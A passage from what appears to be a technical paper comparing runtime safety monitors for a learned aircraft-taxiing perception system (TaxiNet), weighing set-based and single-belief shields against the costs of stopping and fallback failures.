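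A third option is to leave the plane parked. If that counts as 100 stuck runs, its cost is $100c$, which is lower than the envelope's whenever $c$ is below about 0.32. A real taxiing accident costs far more than three times as much as a stopped plane, so with these failure rates the plane should stay parked. The benchmarks are useful for comparing shields, but none of the shields made TaxiNet safe enough to use.

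How much harm getting stuck does depends partly on how well the fallback works. If the fallback always worked, the TaxiNet plane would fail in 25.5% of runs with the envelope and 36% with the single belief. If the fallback failed half the time, the envelope's stuck runs would add nearly 11 percentage points to its failures, making the two totals almost equal at about 36% each, even before counting the inconvenience of stopping.

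*RESCUE* (2026), a study of alarms for robots that learn to act from images and language, also argues that researchers should evaluate any monitor together with the intervention it triggers. An alarm is useful only if an effective response is still available and the benefits of responding outweigh the drawbacks. A different recovery controller or deadline can change which intervention is best.

A set-based monitor is therefore a good choice for a machine whose perception is ambiguous but which can stop safely or look again, such as a slow warehouse robot or a hovering drone with enough battery. A single belief with memory is better when stopping is dangerous, as on a motorway, or when the computer has only microseconds to decide. The single belief needs well-measured error rates because it treats them as exact. With more labelled images from the same conditions, the intervals narrow and the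 envelope's decisions get closer to those of the single belief, so the envelope's extra computation is most useful when data are scarce.
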